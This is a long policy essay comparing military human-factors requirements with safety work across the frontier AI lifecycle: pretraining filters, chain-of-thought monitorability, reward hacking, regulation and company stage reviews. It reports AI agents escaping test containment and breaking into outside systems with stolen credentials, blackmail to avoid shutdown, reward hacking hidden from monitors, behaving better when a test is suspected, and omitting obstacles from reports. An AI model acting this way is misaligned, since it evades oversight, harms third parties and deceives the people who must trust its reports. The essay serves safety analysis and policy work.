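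In the early method, a program removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of hazardous vocabulary, which eliminated about 8% of the documents. In a milder version, a second program rechecked some of these documents and kept the harmless ones. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. In the late method, called circuit breaking, they trained a finished model further to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text.

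Filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well on ordinary test questions, and neither did much damage to the model's other knowledge. They differed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology papers, which anyone who downloads published weights can do. Filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas attackers could usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge afterward.

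The filter ran on 80 chips for about a day and a half, or about 2,900 chip-hours. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, put a full training run for a model of this size at about 20,000 chip-hours. A developer who decides to filter only after training must therefore spend another 20,000 chip-hours training the model again, on top of running the filter. This is the same kind of lock-in as the helicopter's, and retraining a frontier model would take far more compute.

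Filtering has a serious gap, though, because the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking resisted that attack, but no defence resisted fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Developers therefore need late safeguards as well. Filtering also matters less for a company that keeps its weights private, because the company can screen the model's inputs and outputs. These results come from small models taking harmless stand-in tests, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

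As with the Comanche's second seat, one of the two possible mistakes is easier to correct than the other. A company that filters out too much can give trusted users a database of the missing material, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, but it cannot take back the knowledge in an unfiltered model once it has published the weights. By August 2025 several frontier developers had said that they filtered their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

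### What the training data says about AI

Training data may also affect how a model behaves. Much of what people write about AI describes it deceiving or overpowering them, and a model trained to predict that text may learn to behave that way. Tice and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of data and giving them questions that each described a situation and offered two actions. One action was tempting but misaligned (contrary to what the developers intend), such as avoiding a shutdown.

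| Training data | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra documents on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The researchers then gave all the models the same post-training. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. However, the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned harmful requests from users, not deception or the pursuit of power, so the experiment did not compare the best early methods with the best late ones. The model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI also ended up somewhat better than the ordinary one, which we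 would not expect if models simply learned to behave like the AI in their early training text.

This lock-in is weaker than the first table column suggests. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of base training gave most of the benefit. A developer who had left them out at the start could go back to a saved copy from late in the run, and at this scale might use roughly 2,000 chip-hours instead of 20,000.

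In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens (words and parts of words). They introduced safety material to one group of models at the start, to a second after 20% of training and to a third after 60%. The material consisted of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusals and, in some versions, warning tags. A fourth group saw only safe text throughout.

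With ordinary text generation, the safest models after pre-training were those that started on the safety material 20% or 60% of the way through. After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, models that had started at about 20% were the safest. Starting at the beginning was best only with a generation method that uses the warning tags to discard dangerous continuations. Models that started earlier were also trained on more safety material in total, but the amount can't explain why starting at 20% sometimes beat starting at the beginning.

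The models that saw only safe text were the least safe after pre-training. This is compatible with the success of filtering because the two studies measured different things. A model that has never read about a poison can't supply the recipe, but it may also fail to recognise a request for one as harmful. Requiring every developer to remove all harmful text from the start would help prevent models from supplying dangerous information, but might make them worse at recognising harmful requests.

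### Architecture and reasoning that nobody can read

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use other models to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called the opportunity to monitor models this way fragile and recommended that developers consider how their development decisions affect it.

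One of those decisions is how good a model to pre-train. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well they can control what their written reasoning looks like. Models got better at solving problems without written reasoning as the perplexity of their base models fell. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Some architecture changes also improved unwritten reasoning.

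This is awkward because the purpose of pre-training is to lower perplexity. A developer can't remove the side effect later without giving up some of that improvement, and changing the architecture generally means training a new model. Some companies may already have made the decision. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it outputs a word.

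OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up, although it called its two measures imperfect. A model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down. But OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so a pre-training decision could weaken an argument the company makes months later. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

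Earlier results were more reassuring. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found no clear harm from reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, at the scale it examined. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer is easier to monitor than a larger one of similar ability, though it uses more computing power when it runs. A developer can choose between them, but only when it decides how large a model to train. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had little control over their written reasoning and that more post-training reduced it further. By November, its researchers reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase that control. The studies may have differed in their models or methods, but a detailed rule based on the March result could have been out of date within eight months.

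Some of the damage is repairable. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, developed an extra stage of post-training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer. The model produces several chains of thought for the same question. For a one-word answer, the reward is:

log(probability of the answer given its own reasoning) − log(average probability of that answer across all the chains)

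In an invented example, an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three other pieces of reasoning. The average of the four probabilities is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer is equally likely whatever the model writes, the reward is zero, because a monitor would learn nothing from the text about what the model was going to do. A separate penalty discourages the model from giving words new, private meanings.

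To test the method, the researchers first trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to write shorter reasoning. Its monitorability score on difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The extra stage then recovered 56% of the loss on those questions but only 24% on competition mathematics, while preserving most of the reduction in length. This is good evidence that late training can repair damage from other late training, but it does not show that the method can remove an ability to reason silently that a model gained in pre-training.

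### Rewards and training environments

If the tests for a programming task used in reinforcement learning have a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it, for example by ending the program before the tests run. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model that learns to cheat at programming may also start to misbehave in other situations.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) compared remedies that act at different times. The researchers trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and told it about the available cheats. By the end of training, models that learned to hack did so almost every time. The researchers then measured the models' behaviour in unrelated situations, including one where the model is a trading assistant that can gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the rules.

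| Remedy | When it acts | Misalignment score after training (higher is worse) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Close the loopholes | During reward training | No comparable rise |
| Tell the model that hacking is acceptable in this exercise | During reward training | Close to that of models that never hacked |
| Add 56,000 documents that present hacking as acceptable | Before reward training | 0.37 to 0.55 |

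The early remedy made matters worse, although it had appeared to work. After reading the documents, the model described reward hacking favourably and continued to do so when challenged. A reviewer who checked that the developer had applied the remedy, and then asked the model for its opinions, would have approved the worst result in the table.

Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override one the model already has, such as the link between cheating and bad character. That might explain why Tice and colleagues had more success with a similar technique, but the question is open. Jose and Stastny also cite a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of alignment documents often did not persist through later training.

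Learning to reward hack does not lead to the same amount of other misbehaviour in every model. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models at UK AISI. All four learned to hack when the prompt described the loopholes, but misbehaviour elsewhere rose unevenly, and hardly at all in the largest. Telling one model that hacking was acceptable had unclear effects, and the worst scores on two safety tests came from runs with such instructions. Closing the loopholes looks like a more dependable remedy, provided that someone finds them. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that hacking learned before reinforcement learning can grow during it and carry over to new kinds of task, so the timing of the remedy matters too.

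A developer that discovers the problem late can correct the environment and repeat the reward training from an earlier saved copy, which leaves the pre-training intact, or it can try to repair the finished model. Anwar and colleagues applied their repair method to a small model that cheated on 86% of programming problems and hid it from a monitor, which caught only 1.4% of the cheats. After the repair, the model cheated on 27% of problems and the monitor caught 37% of the cheats. The share of answers with undetected cheating fell from about 85% to about 17%, which is a large improvement, but the remaining rate would still be unacceptable in most products.

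Developers can also make mistakes in the reward system. Companies try not to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, because the model might learn to hide its intentions. OpenAI found that it had accidentally done this while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It saw no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the analysis, and noted that Anthropic had made the same mistake. A company would have to discard the affected training and repeat it to be certain of removing any effect, and few managers would want to do that when the harm is only suspected.

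### Tool access and other quick fixes

Tool access is the easiest of these choices to reverse. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. On 1 October, UK AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of the work. These changes did not require a new model, but they could not undo what the agents had already done.

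Developers can correct some behaviour just as quickly. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported that in two tests the model had more often failed to mention obstacles to its work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A change like this costs almost nothing compared with training. A developer can usually retrain, patch or restrict a model within weeks, which is faster than any Army program could have modified 200 helicopters.

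These fixes have limits. Instructions in Codex presumably do not help customers who build their own software on the model, and nobody can impose them on people running published weights. They also leave the underlying model much as it was. Still, where a company controls access to its model, late repair is often easy enough that lock-in alone does not justify an early mandate. A better reason for an early mandate is the harm a model might do before anyone notices it needs repair.

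### Hazards that developers discover after training

The Army could tell engine companies in advance that the T800 must not need more mechanics, because it knew that any engine would need some. An AI developer chooses the data, the computing power and some of the skills it wants, but has to test the model to find out what else it can do. Safety staff therefore cannot write every requirement at the start, even if they join the project that early.

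Even after training, a developer may not know whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues quote its explanation that it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Undesirable behaviour can be just as hard to foresee. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. The assessment found several problems, including harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In dilemmas of this kind, models from across the industry had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic concluded that it needed better safety training, but at first it did not know what was causing the failures. Even if a requirement written before training had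 forbidden blackmail, Anthropic could not have used it to work out which part of the training to change.

Hazards are harder to foresee in AI models than in weapons, but the difference is one of degree. Biological knowledge was a foreseeable hazard, so O'Brien and colleagues could compile their list of terms before training. Previous models also give some warning about the next one, as the M109 did for its planned replacement, but AI developers often hope for abilities that no earlier model had.

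Even if nobody can list the hazards in advance, a rule can still require a developer to search for them at set points, but the search needs to be good. When Golechha and colleagues added prompts suggesting to a misaligned model that it was being tested, its misbehaviour fell by more than when they asked it to behave well. They tried this on only two models and were not confident in the effect, but the result suggests that a model could look safer in a final test than it would be in use.

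A final test may also come too late. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. By the time a company tests a finished model before release, its staff may have spent weeks using an earlier version that had access to the company's code and computers.

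## What laws, buyers and companies require at each stage of AI development

For years, most duties on AI developers began when a model was released. That is too late if a model can do harm while only its developer's staff are using it. Some duties now apply earlier, partly because of an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The table shows which stages of development had duties by December, using OpenAI as the example because it has published a stage-by-stage account.

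| Stage | Law | Pentagon as buyer | OpenAI's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | EU: notify the Commission if the model will pass a computing threshold | Nothing | No stage review |
| Pre-training | EU code: lighter tests at points the company chooses | Nothing | No internet access; monitoring |
| Post-training | Same as pre-training | Nothing | Same, plus safety documents that "should" precede further reward training |
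| Internal use | California: regular summaries of the risks | Nothing | Safety review before it starts |
| Release | EU and California: reports on the model | Tests of the military system built around the model | Second safety review |
| Operation | EU and California: incident reports | Tests with military users | Monitoring and investigation |

Laws, buyers and companies require the least during the stages at the top of the table, when developers decide how large a model to train and what to filter out of its data.

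### The EU's duties and its code of practice

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can work this out in advance, because a common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens (invented figures), that gives:

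6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold. This could happen during planning, but the developer does not have to wait for permission to train.

Article 55 of the Act then requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can demand information and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

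A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Under that chapter, a company writes a safety framework, runs lighter tests at set points during development, and sends the AI Office a full report on the model around the time of release. The company chooses the test points, for example by date, computing power used or number of people with access. The Pentagon gave its program managers similar freedom when it told them to start human systems integration "early" without defining the word.

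The chapter also tells companies to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. It does not say how much is enough, but few of the Pentagon's HSI rules mentioned resources at all.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets the code and California's law. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the first three, but writes that it is in "the early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation. The Army was in a similar position when it had to forecast manpower without a reliable method.

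The AI Act has separate duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and medical devices. The duty closest to a human factors requirement will require developers to design systems for these uses so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist relying on them too much, and stop them. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month.

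### California, New York and federal pre-emption

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, by default every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger.

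*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. One purpose is to gather evidence for later laws, since nobody yet knows which practices work. The report also says that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

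Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Voluntary promises become binding once a company publishes them in that framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. In May, OpenAI (2026) said that its compliance framework applies the "relevant parts" of its approach, while its separate Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, OpenAI can drop those stricter practices without breaking the law, though it may have separated the documents only to give regulators a shorter one.

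The penalties are small for companies this size. A hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's 3% maximum equals about 11 days of revenue for a company of any size.

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

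Federal law could still override these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In November 2026 Ziosi described the federal government as still struggling with the questions SB 53 addresses. Developers have to comply for now, but they have some reason to delay expensive changes until the courts or Congress decide whether the state laws stand.

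Britain has not imposed duties of this kind. In October 2026, UK AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and would work with developers on best practice that might later inform formal standards.

### What the Pentagon asks of AI suppliers

The Pentagon has the most HSI experience of any AI customer. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. These reviews resemble the milestone reviews of the 1980s, and the first comes early enough to change a design.

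The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has also published guidance on HSI testing of AI-enabled systems. It recommends that testers study the operator and the software together and check whether operators understand what the system is doing, trust it too much or too little, and can cope with the workload. Like the Navy's HSI guides, it does not bind program managers. The Pentagon also has fewer people to check the results, because in May 2025 the Defense Secretary ordered the office that oversees operational testing to shrink from 94 staff to 46.

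In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each to develop military uses for their frontier models. The companies had already built the underlying models for other customers, so the Pentagon could not tell them what it wanted before they finished their designs, as it had with engine makers in the T800 competition. It could ask for a better display or a restriction on tools, but hardly for different pre-training data. It also published no scoring weights for these awards, so outsiders cannot tell whether safety work helped any company win.

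*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, argues that a new weapon must pass procurement standards, safety reviews and independent testing, while AI has "no equivalent rules". That claim is too strong for AI inside an autonomous weapon, but close to right for a general-purpose model that staff use for planning or intelligence work. A strategy the Defense Secretary issued in January 2026 called for the newest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to study beforehand how people work with them.

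### The escape in July

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems when some of them got out of the test environment. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the incident based on OpenAI's reports. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service for distributing software packages. The same service gave them a way onto the internet.

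The agents broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and were looking for information they needed for their task. The package service became unstable and failed on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the problem as a security incident the next day.

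OpenAI's rules had a gap at this stage. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards for a model with "High" capability before deployment, but required them during development only if the model reached the next level, "Critical". OpenAI first rated a model Critical on 1 September 2026, when *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity. The July models could therefore be dangerous enough to break into another company and still not trigger the rule for models in development. EU law may have had a similar gap, because the AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

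In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Before July, the company had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It now required monitoring for all reward training and evaluations that gave tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a monitor flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

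The next escape came on 20 September. An agent in an information-search training task found a configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person started looking into it three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. If the alert was of the most serious kind, that was far longer than the August rule allowed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks in two independent layers.

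California sued OpenAI on 16 November, asking a court to order better safeguards. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The complaint says OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

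The suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition, much older areas of law than SB 53. It also shows how much "trust but verify" depends on what a company discloses. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Even if California won on every claim, the ruling would come well after the decisions it is challenging.

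### OpenAI's stage reviews

Two days after the suit, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The safeguards differ between stages because the model's surroundings change.

OpenAI writes that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it concentrates on containment. It trains frontier models without live internet access, inside restricted software environments, virtual machines and network barriers. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out, so that staff can find weaknesses before a research model does. OpenAI says it is stricter here than after release because the models have not finished their safety training, people cannot look at every action, and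 experiments can be very large. One experiment used 10,000 agents on a mathematical problem about the flow of fluids.

A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into an experiment. If Control Room fails, the models' output also stops. The engineering is sound, but in September people spent hours deciding what to do, and a faster switch would have saved less than a minute. The more useful change is that OpenAI's system now pauses the work automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

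OpenAI's first safety review comes before employees use the model outside the research environment. Once they do, the model can reach the internet and the company's messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI calls a large change in risk. Staff test whether the model behaves as intended, whether it tries to get around restrictions, and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Some tests replay records of employees' programming work to see what the new model would have done. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public.

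To release a model, OpenAI runs more safety tests, reviews monitoring alerts from internal use, and publishes a report called a system card. Outside organisations also test its most capable models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI has delayed GPT-6.1 Astra and other models because the company was not yet ready to meet its own safety standards. A review that sometimes delays a product has more influence than many MANPRINT assessments did.

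OpenAI also wants structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before a frontier model continues reinforcement learning. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September during the pause, proposes that these documents include technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of past incidents. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that new capabilities make them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. It says such documents "should be required", although in Army contracts the word "should" did not commit a contractor to anything.

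All these reviews take place inside the company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can accept or reject, and a committee of the nonprofit foundation's board oversees them. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring. The Army's personnel chief had less power and could only object. But many AI executives and staff own part of the company whose product they are reviewing, while an Army program's reviewers did not have shares in the contractor.

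### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared large developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies share features such as conditions for halting deployment or development, dates for evaluations, and internal and external oversight. They differ mainly in what the company must do if it is not ready.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind a model's abilities. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a weaker one, arguing that if careful companies stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. The reports can cover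 internal use as well as released products. Outsiders may learn more from them than they did under the old policy, but a company can publish an alarming report and continue training.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches one needs a safety case review before its public launch. The company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The internal reviews come at about the same point as OpenAI's first stage review, though only for some models.

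Each company can rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did. This flexibility is useful when the science changes within months, as it has for written reasoning. But a company is most likely to want to weaken its rules when they have become expensive to follow.

### Outside assessors and the three dismissals

A company can make its reviews more credible by letting outsiders watch them. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first assessors. The arrangements include a secure workspace at OpenAI, a process for disputes, and rules on publication and conflicts of interest.

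The assessors have less access than Altman's phrase suggested. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation with an employee it has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The pilot is still an improvement on testing only a finished model, because the assessors can see some internal models and training processes. But they might need permission for the kind of casual conversation in which a soldier stationed at the Comanche contractor's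 plant could probably learn about a problem.

The question of who may talk to outsiders had already come up in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called it a breach of trust. Chan reports that OpenAI denied the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details.

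The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had told him it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July escape. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

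Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. A company needs to protect details that could help someone steal a model or attack its systems. But the dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI was justified, because they now know that they may lose their jobs over a misjudged conversation with an evaluator, and they may not know what they are allowed to say. Perrow heard of nothing this severe in the Navy, where people were rarely penalized for neglecting human factors and those who argued for more attention to the subject were mostly ignored.

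SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR, even when the company has invited it in.

### Shortened tests and the 20% pledge

Reviews also need time. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to test some new models, while at least one tester had been given six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient,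 partly by automating them.

Automation can shorten a test without making it worse, so the number of days is a poor measure of quality by itself. A fixed launch date is more worrying, because it may leave too little time to fix the problems testers find. The Army's 1991 rule protected some of that time by requiring a human factors assessment to begin six months before a milestone. SB 53 sets no minimum period for testing.

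Computing power is as important as time, since researchers need it to train and study models. In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that was to work out within four years how to control AI much more capable than people. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

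Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, the share of computing power would have been smaller than it sounded. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of computing power when it promises 20 of them, and then uses 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units over the next four years. The promised 20 units are 0.5% of the 4,000 it uses. OpenAI also published no yearly schedule and named nobody outside the company to check, so the team had little to cite when managers refused a request.

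OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it introduced in August 2026 adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. This addition grows with the amount of work, and under the company's rules a project that does not provide for monitoring should not run. A busy manager would therefore find monitoring much harder to put off than a research team's request for more chips. However, the monitoring is for catching misbehaviour, whereas the Superalignment team was supposed to find out how to prevent it.

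## How a lifecycle safety requirement for frontier AI could be built

AI companies have to show very little evidence to anyone before they start pre-training. A lifecycle requirement would make them produce safety evidence at every stage, from planning to operation. Going by the HSI record, it would need written requirements at the start, someone with the authority to stop work, safety to count in decisions about contracts or licences, protected staff and funding, checkable criteria, and independent review. All six are harder to arrange for an AI model than for a helicopter, and some would have to take a different form.

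### Requirements written before training

The T800's staffing limit worked because the Army wrote it down before companies designed the engine. Stinger's requirements said the weapon had to be "portable" but didn't define the term, so nobody could design to it. An AI developer has a harder job because it cannot list every hazard in advance.

The National Research Council's 2007 committee saw a milder version of this problem in military software and warned against fixing requirements too soon. In one example, a buyer hastily demands a response time of one second, which rules out cheaper ready-made parts, and prototypes later show that four seconds would have been acceptable. But the committee thought it equally risky to leave human requirements completely undefined. As a compromise, it proposed describing the capabilities a system needs, adding detail as people learn more, and being precise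 early only where vagueness would be dangerous.

An AI developer could follow the same advice. Before pre-training, it can set exact requirements for containment, data filtering and when to test. It usually can't do this for behaviour, so it would name the harm it wants to prevent and set a deadline for producing a test for it. This could fail if the developer keeps postponing the deadline. Precise rules can also go out of date, as the changing findings about models' written reasoning suggest.

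Analysts can anticipate some human problems from a diagram. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) mark on the diagram each point where a person and an AI system exchange information, and ask how the exchange could fail. In their invented example, an AI advises air traffic controllers where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. If the advice takes too long to understand, a busy controller might ignore the system or follow it blindly. Larwood and colleagues do not test whether their method finds problems that other methods miss. Still, a developer could use it to examine how staff respond to a monitor's alert, the step that took OpenAI so long in the September escape.

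### Someone who can stop a run

Neither the Army's personnel chief, who could only object, nor the official whose post Congress created in 2008 could stop a program. OpenAI has proposed a stronger check for reward training. According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, several senior managers would review the safety case for a run, and each would have a veto. They might include a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

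Three vetoes are much better than one only if the three people judge separately. If each independently has an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. If all three rely on the same summary from the team that wants to start the run, the chance may be little better than 50%. All three would also work for the company, so a law could give one of the vetoes to someone the company does not pay.

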